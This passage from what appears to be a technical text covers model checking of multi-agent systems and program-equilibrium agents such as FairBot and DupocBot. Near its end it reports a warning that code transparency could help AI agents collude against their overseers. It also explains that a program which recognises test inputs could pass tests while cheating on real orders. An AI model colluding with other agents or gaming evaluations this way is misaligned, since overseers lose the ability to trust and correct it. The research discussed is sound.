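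For 20 pairs, a checker can chain 20 copies of the flowchart. Wherever one copy would end at "in the set", the combined flowchart continues to the first question about the next pair. The result has 60 questions and describes all 1.1 trillion reachable states.

The checker also represents the model's steps as a diagram, so it can work on whole sets of states at once. It starts with the initial states, computes in a single operation every state one step away, adds these to the set, and repeats until the set stops growing. The method is exact because a diagram contains the same information as the list it replaces.

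The.size of the diagram depends heavily on the order of the questions. Suppose 20 buyers and their 20 sellers each record whether their payment went through, and the set contains the states in which every buyer's record matches its seller's. If the questions about each buyer and its seller are next to each other, the diagram needs 60 questions. If the questions about all the buyers come first, the diagram has to distinguish 2²⁰ combinations of answers and needs more than 3 million questions. For some sets, no order gives a small diagram.

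Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, measured the benefit of using diagrams by building two checkers into one tool, one that lists states individually and one that uses diagrams. Both had to determine whether an agent could force a counter to its maximum. Listing states individually took over 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states, while using diagrams took less than an hour and a half for over 3 million.

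Diagrams work less well when they also have to represent strategies. In the cake-cutting example with only 29 reachable states, Čermák and colleagues found that the intermediate diagrams grew to about a billion nodes.

### Looking for short failures

Bounded model checking looks for a counterexample of limited length. The checker builds a logical formula that can be made true only if such a run exists, with a separate yes-or-no variable for each fact at each moment in the run. A program called a satisfiability solver then searches for values of these variables that make the formula true.

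For one buyer and one seller, two moments are enough to find the lost notices. The formula requires that:

- at time 0, nothing has happened;
- the model allows the step from time 0 to time 1;
- the model can stay in the time 1 state for ever;
- at time 1, the buyer has paid and the data have not arrived.

The solver finds a solution in which the notice has not arrived at time 1. This is the run where the channel loses every copy. If there had been no solution, the checker would have added another moment and tried again. For 20 pairs and runs of 60 steps, the formula needs 3,660 variables for the facts. Solvers can often handle formulas of this size, though some small formulas are very hard to solve.

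Any failure found by a bounded search is real, but a search that finds none may have stopped too early. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues explain in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2020) that a bounded check can confirm an "eventually" property if the event happens on every path within the limit, and otherwise leaves the answer open. For an "always" property, the check can find a violation but cannot rule one out.

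A bounded search is conclusive if the engineer knows how many steps it must cover. Every reachable state of one pair is at most three steps from the start, so a search of three steps can establish that the pair never reaches a forbidden state. If 20 pairs act one at a time, the limit is 60 steps. For less regular models, finding the limit may be as hard as the original check. Questions about ability are harder to translate, because the solver looks for one run, whereas a strategy must work on every run the other agents could cause.

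### Skipping equivalent orders

If agents act one at a time, many runs differ only in the order of unrelated actions. Suppose 20 sellers have each received a notice and are about to deliver. They can deliver in 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which together pass through 2²⁰ states. If the property concerns only the first seller's delivery, the order of the other deliveries does not matter, and a checker can follow a single order through 21 states.

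Partial-order reduction finds such savings automatically. In each state, the checker explores some of the available actions and postpones the rest, provided that:

- the explored and postponed actions cannot block each other, and lead to the same state in either order;
- the explored actions do not change any fact that the property mentions;
- the checker does not postpone any action for ever.

The reduction preserves properties that don't use the "next" operator. It doesn't shrink the four-state model, where all the agents act at every step. It also does little to shrink the state space when sellers draw on the same stock, because the order in which they act then determines which of them gets the last item.

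*STV+Reductions* (Kurpiewski, Pazderski and colleagues, 2021) added this method to STV, a tool that looks for strategies when agents see only part of the state. The work responded to earlier case studies of voting procedures, in which state explosion had limited verification to "toy models". The tool can also confirm that a smaller model gives a group of agents the same abilities as the original, if the engineer supplies a table matching the states of the two models. Finding the smaller model automatically is at least as hard as the original check.

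### Merging states and answering "unknown"

Abstraction makes a model smaller by merging states that differ only in some detail. For example, an engineer could merge two states, s1 and s2, in which the buyer has paid and is waiting for the data. The merged model has two kinds of steps. A "may" step exists if at least one of the merged states has it, and a "must" step exists if all of them do.

A property about all paths is true in the original model if it holds on every path of may steps, and false if a path of must steps violates it. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". In the example:

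- "The data never arrive unless the buyer has paid" is true, because it holds in all three states of the merged model.
- "Whenever the buyer has paid, the data eventually arrive" is unknown. The merged state may stay as it is for ever, as s1 can, or may lead to delivery, as s2 does, but neither is a must step.

The checker then refines the abstraction. The suspicious path stays in the merged state forever, which is possible in s1 but not in s2. The two states differ in whether the notice has arrived, so the checker splits the merged state on that fact. It then finds that the property is true if the engineer assumes that the channel is fair, and false otherwise.

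With 20 pairs, the merged model has 3²⁰ states, about 3.5 billion, or 300 times fewer than before. Abstraction saves the most when the property depends on few details, and it saves nothing if refinement has to restore all the removed details. Allowing the third answer adds little computation. Jamroga and colleagues show that the computation required grows only linearly with the number of truth values, and that an ordinary checker can do the checking after a translation.

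Malvone lists abstraction with refinement and limits on the agents' memory among the ways to approach model checking for ATL\* with partial information and perfect recall. Because this problem is undecidable, abstraction with refinement must, on some models, either stop at "unknown" or keep refining forever.

### Checking one pair at a time

If the 20 pairs share nothing, no pair can affect another, so a commitment that holds in the four-state model of one pair also holds for all 20. The engineer can check those four states instead of the 1.1 trillion in the combined model.

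Pairs that interact need assumptions about each other. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, give a rule for a group of agents that each have their own goal:

1. For each agent, write an assumption, which is a small model of how the rest of the system might behave.
2. Check that the agent can reach its goal in any surroundings that fit the assumption.
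3. Check that the agents it interacts with really do fit the assumption.
4. Conclude that the group can reach all the goals together.

The assumption can safely allow behaviour that never occurs in the real system, because a strategy that works against a set of behaviours also works against any subset of them. But if the assumption allows too much, the agent may fail step 2 even though it would succeed in the real system.

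Step 3 also prevents circular reasoning, which is a particular danger with conditional commitments. It may be true that a buyer will eventually pay if the seller delivers, and that the seller will eventually deliver if the buyer pays. Both statements are still true if the two agents wait for each other forever. The rule avoids this circularity because it checks the agent's surroundings without assuming anything about the agent.

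The reduction fails when buyers share a budget. Suppose that one firm owns all 20 buyers, each purchase costs 10, and the firm has 150 to spend. The bank refuses the sixteenth payment for lack of money, but a model of one pair never shows such a refusal. The rule requires that no two agents control the same variable, and here every buyer changes the budget. The firm could restore independence by giving 15 of the buyers an allowance of 10 each, but then a buyer without an allowance could not use money that another had left unspent.

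Mikulski and colleagues tested the rule on a model in which a coercer may punish voters for how they voted. They checked whether the first voter can avoid punishment unless they vote for candidate 1. The model of the whole system grew by a factor of 23 with each additional voter, reaching 6.4 million states with five, and the check then exceeded the two-hour limit. With a simplified coercer as the assumption, the model grew by a factor of only 7. The check succeeded with six voters and 386,000 states, but not with seven.

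Writing good assumptions takes skill, so Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga (2022), in *STV+AGR*, generate them automatically by combining the agents close to the one under test and removing every variable that agent does not read. On a similar voting model, their tool ran out of memory with four voters when it checked the whole system, but with the generated assumption it finished in 11 seconds with five. They note that the group in this test was a single voter, so they did not need to divide its goal among several agents.

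### Proving a property for any number of agents

Identical pairs allow a different reduction, even if they share a budget. A checker can count how many pairs are in each of the four states instead of recording the state of each pair. Twenty pairs then have at most 1,771 combinations of counts, and the checker can work out the remaining budget from the counts. If the property concerns one particular buyer, the checker can track that buyer's pair separately and count the other 19, which gives at most 6,160 combinations.

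The number of agents in a marketplace may not be known in advance. A cutoff is a number c such that a property holds for every number of agents exactly when it holds for c of them, so one finite check covers an infinite family of systems. Finding cutoffs is impossible in general, but *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) gives a method for a restricted class of systems. The agents must be copies of one template, and each action must involve either a single agent or all of them. The property cannot use the "next" operator, which could be used to count the agents and would make the problem undecidable.

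In one example, a group of robots is on a track, and any robot that halts should know that every other robot is in the goal region. For 100 robots, this amounts to 9,900 statements, one for each ordered pair. Because the robots are identical, checking one statement is enough. This shortcut would also work for sellers that run the same software, but not for rival firms with different agents.

An engineer should not guess a cutoff. For example, the bank never refuses a payment when the firm has 15 buyers but does when it has 16, so any cutoff for that property is at least 16. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) notes that every safety property of a given system has a cutoff, but it may be far too large to use. For systems in which one process can signal to all the others, the cutoff can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

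Other methods need no cutoff. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes how to reason about any number of agents in first-order logic without first reducing the problem to a finite model.

### How far strategic model checkers get

MCMAS+ checked a NetBill model with 10¹⁶ states, but it did not have to search for strategies. Tools that do can only handle much smaller models.

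| Tool | Model | What agents see | States | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCMAS-SLK | 17 diners | part of the state | 9.4 million | 768 seconds |
| STV, with an assumption | 6 voters and a coercer | part of the state | 386,000 | 135 seconds |
| MCMAS-SL[1G] | 6 processes sharing a resource | everything | 257 | 60,851 seconds |
| ATL\*AS | 6 processes sharing a resource | everything | 257 | 21 seconds |
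| ATL\*AS | an attacker and two defenders | everything | over 1 million | under 1 hour |

The number of states is a poor guide to the difficulty. MCMAS-SL[1G], a checker for the one-goal fragment of strategy logic, needed 17 hours for 257 states. It had to determine whether each process could always avoid waiting forever, using strategies with memory, unlike the diners' strategies. ATL\*AS was about 2,800 times faster on the same 257 states, which Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli attribute to smaller automata, a better algorithm for solving the resulting game, and a simpler logic. According to *Hyper Strategy Logic* (2024), HyMASMC is also much faster than MCMAS-SL[1G] on this kind of problem, but a model with about 15,000 states was too large for it.

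Long formulas can be just as limiting. In a model with about 1,000 states, ATL\*AS checked whether two agents could make a series of events happen in order. Checking time grew steadily up to 11 events and exponentially from 12, and the tool failed at 19 because it could not build the automaton for the formula. This test and the attacker test used runs that end after a fixed time. Checking endless runs can take several orders of magnitude longer, so a commitment with a deadline may be far easier to check than one to keep trading indefinitely.

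The attacker model also has a shared budget, which two defenders use to pay for each action they take to protect five servers. ATL\*AS calculated the smallest budget that lets them keep the servers safe over ten steps, which was between 10 and 14 depending on how the defenders judged suspicious activity. The logic assumes that agents see everything, so the model limits what the defenders may do to a server according to how suspicious they are of it. But they can still use information that would be hidden in practice to choose among the allowed actions, so real defenders might need a larger budget.

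### Looking for a good enough strategy

When an exact check takes too long, a tool can try to bound the answer with two easier checks. The upper bound assumes that the seller has full information. If the seller could not deliver a readable file even then, it cannot do so with partial information. The lower bound tests a stricter condition than necessary, for example that at every step the seller knows of an action that brings it closer to delivery. If both checks give the same answer, that answer is correct. Otherwise the result is "unknown". This happens when a seller doesn't know which of two keys to use, because the upper bound gives "yes" and the lower bound gives "no".

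Jamroga and Kurpiewski propose a different approach that starts from a flawed strategy and repairs it:

1. Find a strategy that would win if the agent saw everything.
2. List the conflicts, where the strategy requires different actions in states that look the same to the agent.
3. For each set of such states, look for choices that remove conflicts without letting the system reach any new states, and then for choices that reduce the reachable states without adding conflicts.
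4. Repeat until nothing improves or time runs out.
5. If there are no conflicts left, the agent can use the strategy.

They compared this method with the two bounds and with DominoDFS, which searches directly for strategies the agent can use and discards any choice that leaves more outcomes open than another. Each method had about 90 seconds. Each row gives the results for ten models.

| Model | States | Bounds agree | DominoDFS finds a strategy | Repair removes every conflict |
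| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, few states look alike | 10 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Random, few states look alike | 1,000 | 0% | out of time | 100% |
| Random, many states look alike | 10 | 80% | 100% | 20% |
| Random, many states look alike | 1,000 | 0% | out of time | 10% |
| One drone measuring pollution | 330 | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| One drone measuring pollution | 10,648 | 0% | out of time | 60% |

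Repair works very well if the agent can tell most states apart and poorly if it can't. The percentages exclude models in which the agent could not win even with full information, about 30% of the random ones. For those models, the method gives a definite "no" at step 1. If conflicts remain at the end, the result is inconclusive, since a different starting strategy might have led to a usable one. The flawed strategy may still be useful as a plan that usually works, but it doesn't guarantee success.

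A language model can also propose the strategies. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) look for natural strategies, which are short lists of rules. With three facts, three logical connectives, two actions and a total size of four, their upper limit is about 45 trillion candidates. Their tool prompts the language model Qwen3-32B for a list of rules, and a model checker then tests whether the rules guarantee the goal. If they do not, the language model can try again with an explanation of what went wrong.

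The tool gave the right result in 92% of 1,411 tests. That figure leaves out 51 cases in which the language model's answer was cut off, and counting them as failures would lower it to about 89%. The tool handled a model with 50 states and a group of 11 agents in about 200 seconds. NatSTV, an earlier tool that searches exhaustively, took 312 seconds with 12 states and ran out of time with 14. The comparison is a little unfair to NatSTV, because an exhaustive search that finishes without finding a strategy proves that there is none. If the language model finds nothing, there may be no strategy, or only one with more rules than the limit allows, or the language model may have missed it. Aruta and colleagues can rule out the last two possibilities only when an ordinary ATL check shows that no strategy of any kind would work.

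These methods are therefore better suited to showing that a seller can deliver than to showing that it cannot take the money without delivering. One strategy is enough to show that the seller can deliver, however the tool found it, as long as a model checker has confirmed it. To show that the seller cannot cheat, the engineer has to rule out every strategy for cheating, and a heuristic search that finds none doesn't prove that none exists.

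## Policies that read each other's code

Repeated trade can give a seller a reason to deliver instead of keeping the money. Another remedy is for the two owners to show each other their agents' source code beforehand, which can work even in a single sale. The buyer's policy can then be "pay if I can verify that you will deliver", a conditional commitment that depends on a fact about the seller's program.

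Suppose payment and delivery happen at the same moment, so neither agent can wait to see what the other does. The table gives the payoffs, buyer's first, for the same sale as before (data worth 15, a price of 10 and a delivery cost of 6).

| | Seller sends the data | Seller sends nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer pays | 5, 4 | −10, 10 |
| Buyer does not pay | 15, −6 | 0, 0 |

Each side does better by holding back, whatever the other does, but both would rather trade than not. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Paying or sending counts as "cooperating" (C), and holding back counts as "defecting" (D).

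### Cooperating only with exact copies

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs that can read each other's code, where no owner gains by changing only their own program. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the owners choose programs. Tennenholtz's main example is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and trace the idea to the 1980s.

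For the data sale, CliqueBot would be one text containing the code for both roles. If both owners submit it, the buyer pays and the seller sends the data. If the seller's owner submits anything else, the buyer does not pay and the seller earns at most 0 instead of 4. The buyer's owner is in the same position, so trade is now an equilibrium in a single sale, without any reputation to protect. (Never trading is still an equilibrium too.)

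Exact matching is fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that both agents will defect if one copy has an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Agents built separately by two rival firms would not match. The firms could agree on a list of acceptable programs, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

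### Why no program can predict every other program

It would be better for the buyer's program to predict what the seller's program will do, but no program can do this for every seller. For any Turing machine M, there is a seller whose program runs M and then sends the data. This seller sends the data if and only if M halts, so a buyer that could predict every seller could also determine which Turing machines halt, which is impossible.

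Allowing only programs that halt doesn't solve the problem. A seller's program can contain a copy of the buyer's predictor, apply it to itself and do the opposite of the prediction, so every predictor that always halts is wrong about some seller. The buyer could instead run the seller's program, but if the seller's program does the same, neither finishes. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

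Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge tried using model checking to find combinations of actions consistent with every program's conditions. Barasz and colleagues object that there are often several such combinations, or none. If both programs follow the rule "cooperate if and only if the other does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it.

The buyer can refuse to pay any seller it cannot verify, so it doesn't need to predict what every seller will do. It only needs a test that never approves a seller that will cheat, such as requiring a formal proof that the seller won't. Researchers have made this workable by restricting what the programs may depend on and limiting the length of the proofs.

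### Modal agents

Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, which cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Peano arithmetic is the standard formal theory of whole numbers, and it can express facts about programs and proofs because both can be coded as numbers. If □φ means "φ is provable", FairBot's rule against an opponent X is

FairBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with FairBot)

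FairBot is a modal agent, meaning its action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts toward it and toward certain simpler modal agents. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it reacts to how its opponent's code is written rather than to what the code does.

An algorithm can compute how any two modal agents act toward each other. It works out their actions at level 0, level 1 and so on, where a statement counts as "provable" at a given level if it is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so everything counts as provable there. The actions eventually stop changing, and these final actions are what the agents actually do. The table shows the action of the agent named first.

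| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | All higher levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against a program that always defects | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against a program that always cooperates | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against a program that always cooperates | C | C | D | D |

FairBot therefore cooperates with itself, even though mutual defection would also seem consistent. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so a FairBot buyer pays even a seller that would have sent the data for free. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. This proof may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the last row takes an extra level to settle.

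Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent must consider how its opponent treats some third party if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against the program that always cooperates. They also showed that no program is best against every opponent, because for any program X there is another that cooperates with every program except X.

### Searching for a proof within a budget

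No computer can run FairBot, because its search for a proof never ends when no proof exists. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) uses a version that limits the length of the proofs it searches for. This version, DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", checks every text of up to k characters. It cooperates if one of them is a valid proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

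DupocBot always halts, and no opponent can exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements. However, it can cooperate only if its budget k is large enough. With k = 10, DupocBot defects even against a program that always cooperates, because ten characters are too few to prove anything about that program.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is harder to predict because each copy needs a proof that the other cooperates, which seems to require a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on forever. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, around 95% expected the search to fail and the program to defect.

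The explanation is Löb's theorem. It states that if a proof system containing Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy. If P has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. This follows directly from the code, so the proof system can prove it:

□ₖP → P

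where □ₖ means "provable in at most k characters". A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch proved, then implies that P has a proof within the budget for every sufficiently large k. Both copies find a proof, so both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless series of predictions by using a sentence that refers to itself. Ignoring lengths, it starts from the assumption that the system proves □P → P. A standard construction gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". The argument then runs as follows:

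1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable as well, because it is equivalent to L.
2. The system can verify its own proofs, so "L is provable" is also provable.
3. Combining these gives a proof of P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
4. By the assumption, P is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, P is true.
5. But that is exactly what L states, so the steps so far amount to a proof of L.
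6. L is therefore provable, and by step 4, P is true.

The system can carry out all these steps itself, so the result is a proof of P. When proofs are limited to k characters, the proof gets longer as k grows, mainly because it has to include the number k. That number has only about log k digits, so a large enough k exceeds the length required. Critch and colleagues leave calculating the exact lengths as an open problem, so an engineer does not know how large k has to be.

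By the same argument, two copies of CupodBot(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. A proof that CupodBot defects against its copy would make it defect, so by Löb's theorem it does. An engineer who wants agents to trade should therefore make proof of cooperation trigger the trade, rather than have the agents trade by default unless they find proof of defection.

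Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot can cooperate with a program that isn't an exact copy of itself. Critch proved that two programs with different code and different budgets cooperate if both budgets are large enough and each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. The length of the proofs they consider must also grow fast enough with the length of the opponent's code. DupocBot may still defect against a cooperative seller if the seller's code is hard to analyse.

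### Verifying "if I cooperate, you cooperate"

DupocBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues also define CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove the conditional statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". By Löb's theorem, two copies of CIMCIC again cooperate with each other, even though each copy's decision depends on the other's.

An implication can be true just because its antecedent is false. This weakness led El Kholy to define strong commitments. It isn't a problem for CIMCIC, because CIMCIC cooperates when it finds a proof of the implication. That makes the antecedent true, so its opponent must cooperate too.

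The weakness does matter for DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues stated that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved instead that DIMCID defects against everyone when its budget is large enough. If the implication were provable, DIMCID would defect, so "I cooperate" would be false and the implication would be true for any opponent. Löb's theorem therefore provides a proof of the implication. The rule sounds like reasonable self-defence, and the mistake went uncorrected for four years, which is a good reason to check such reasoning by machine.

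None of these programs is practical as written, because the number of texts to check grows exponentially with k. With 100 possible characters, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters. But Critch and colleagues note that two copies of DupocBot would finish in a fraction of a second if the first text they tried was the right proof. A seller could therefore send a proof with its code so that the buyer only has to check it, much as an agent might have to attach a proof to each tool call.

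### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. The conjecture would follow if the programs had to take opposite actions, because nobody can exploit DupocBot, so it could not be the one to cooperate. The programs are mirror images, but that does not guarantee opposite actions, because the proof checker inside them need not treat C and D alike. If its notation for D were longer than its notation for C, one program might find a proof within its budget while the other just missed the mirror image of that proof.

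Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by specifying a symmetric proof system. It consists of Peano arithmetic, a symbol for each of the two actions, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The system includes this axiom in both orders. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Their argument, which they call transposition, then works for every k:

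1. Take any valid proof and swap the two action symbols throughout. The axioms of arithmetic do not contain them, the action axiom turns into its other version, and the rules of logic treat both symbols alike. The result is a valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping the actions in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot's code, and vice versa.
3. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. Swapping turns this statement into "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is what CupodBot tries to prove. The two searches therefore succeed or fail together.
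4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because nobody can exploit DupocBot.
5. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

A sentence refers to a program by a code number, and swapping the action symbols in step 2 would leave an ordinary number unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build each program's name out of the action symbols, so that the swap turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

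In the data sale, a DupocBot buyer would get the data from a CupodBot seller without paying. The buyer would gain 15 and the seller would lose 6. The result settles the conjecture for this proof system but not for every system that Critch and colleagues allowed.

### Checking the theory in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics with a small proof checker at its core. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months to write. The researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, and language models from Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable families wrote most of the code.

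The proof checker rejects any faulty step, so readers don't have to trust the language models, but they do have to trust an existing library of mathematical logic and confirm that ten basic definitions mean what they should. About 96,000 of the lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs without the verification becoming too long, a fact used in step 2 of the argument for Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the length of the verification grows in proportion to the length of the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for the argument.

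They used this framework to determine what happens when programs from a small library meet. Besides DupocBot and CupodBot, the main library contains:

- CooperateBot and DefectBot, which always take the same action;
- TitForTatBot, which cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot;
- DBot, which defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates;
- OBot, which cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot;
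- EBot, which defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot, and cooperates with the rest if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent.

The table shows what the program on the left does when it meets the program at the top. For example, DupocBot defects against CupodBot, while CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot. All programs have the same large budget. A question mark means the action depends on an unsolved problem.

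| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| TitForTatBot | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | C |
| DBot | D | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| OBot | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| EBot | D | D | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| DupocBot | C | D | C | D? | D | D? | C | D |
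| CupodBot | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D |

Duclaux and colleagues then gave each player 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for exploiting the other and −1 for being the victim. Allowing owners to choose programs at random, they found three groups of equilibria:

- In the cooperative group, both players always cooperate and earn 2.
- In an isolated equilibrium, both choose CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. They both cooperate with probability 11/18 and earn 1.5 on average.
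- In the last group, both players always defect and earn 0.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each owner chooses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, which deters the other from choosing DefectBot. For example, if the other owner chooses CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DupocBot one third, DefectBot earns 3 × ⅔ + 0 × ⅓ = 2, which is no better than cooperating.

The researchers also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. When the researchers added two programs that each defect against one particular opponent, one of which targets DupocBot, the share of populations that ended in full cooperation fell to 97.5%. These results depend on which programs are in the library, but two copies of DupocBot are in equilibrium whatever other programs exist. Since no program can exploit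 DupocBot, replacing either copy can't yield a higher payoff than mutual cooperation.

### Proving that a search fails

The question marks in the table come from cases where DupocBot can cooperate only by proving that some search fails. Suppose a seller keeps a blacklist and sends the data unless it can prove, within k characters, that the buyer is on it. Duclaux and colleagues study such a program, whose blacklist contains only CupodBot(k). Against DupocBot(k), its search fails, so it cooperates. But DupocBot cooperates in return only if it finds a proof, also within k characters, that the seller's search fails.

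Anyone can check the proof that a successful search finds, whereas a failed search leaves no such evidence. DupocBot could prove the failure by going through all the texts one by one, but this proof would be far longer than k.

No general method can always fit a proof that a search failed into that search's own budget. To show this, Duclaux and colleagues define a program that searches for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The search cannot succeed, because the program would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so the search fails and the program defects. If a proof of this failure always fitted into the budget, it would lead to a proof, also within the budget, that the program defects, and the search would have succeeded.

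This still leaves open whether a short proof exists in a particular case, such as the seller with the blacklist. The answer depends on how hard it is for a proof system to prove its own consistency. Anything follows from a contradiction, including "the buyer is on the blacklist". So if the system had a proof of a contradiction a little shorter than k, the seller's search would succeed. A proof that the search fails must therefore show that the system has no proof of a contradiction of length up to about k.

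For any particular length n, the system can prove that it has no contradiction of length up to n. Friedman and Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least nᵋ symbols for some positive ε. DupocBot would need a proof of about n symbols, and Duclaux and colleagues know of no result on whether one exists. If DupocBot can find such a proof, it and the seller with the blacklist both cooperate, but if none exists, DupocBot defects.

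This uncertainty affects 9 of the 78 pairings that Duclaux and colleagues examined among twelve programs. It also affects PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to programs with limited budgets, given the right parameters. The PrudentBot that Duclaux and colleagues built uses the same budget k for both searches and cooperates with itself only if it can find a short enough proof that a search fails.

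In their main results, Duclaux and colleagues assume that there are no short proofs that a proof search will fail. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the simulated populations of the eight main programs still reach full cooperation. An engineer can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the buyer a much larger budget than the seller, since a long enough proof of failure always exists. It is safer to design the seller to deliver when it finds a proof than when it fails to find one.

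### When agents see only part of the code

Barasz and colleagues describe the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as the most artificial part of their setting. A seller might show the buyer one program and run another, or refuse to show its code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore consider programs that receive only partial information about each other.

They say that a player has "undetectable deviations" if it could replace its program with one that takes any desired action and looks the same to the opponent, whatever the original program and whatever information that program receives. They proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria in which nobody randomises are exactly the corresponding Nash equilibria of the original game. If the opponent cannot see the substitution, its action stays the same, so the player can switch to whatever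 action is best against it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that action is always to defect.

In the data sale, the trade fails even if only the seller can deviate undetected. The seller then never sends the data in equilibrium, so the buyer never pays.

In black-box testing, the buyer can run the seller's program but not read it. Suppose the buyer places 1,000 test orders and the program fulfils all of them. The seller's owner could have submitted a program that fulfils those orders but keeps the money from all others. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters this only if the program cannot distinguish test inputs from real ones. The buyer would therefore learn more from tests hidden among real orders than from a larger number of tests in an environment the program can recognise.

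The experiments with the eight programs also measured how much information is enough for cooperation. A "transparency" of 0 means that a program learns nothing about which program it faces, and 1 means that it knows exactly. A program cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to facing an opponent that it would cooperate with at a transparency of 1. The table shows the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists, both when the signal about the opponent reflects how it behaves and when it reflects how its code is written.

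| Probability required | Signal about behaviour | Signal about code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every simulated population at or above these thresholds reached full cooperation, and none below them did. This exact pattern depends on assuming that short proofs of failure do not exist. If they do, there is no single threshold, but full cooperation still occurs at high transparency. Duclaux and colleagues warn that what helps trading partners cooperate could also help AI agents collude against the people or systems overseeing them.

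### Language models as players

A language model can write a program for such games and read its opponent's without having to prove anything. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well language models predict a program's behaviour from its code. They gave the models 239 programs written by people for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

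The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time with the original code and 84.2% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in it with random strings, so it was relying mostly on the logic of the code. Still, an error rate of about one in eight is too high for a buyer that needs a guarantee, and these sellers had not tried to hide anything. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Newer language models would probably be more accurate, but their predictions still wouldn't prove what a program will do.

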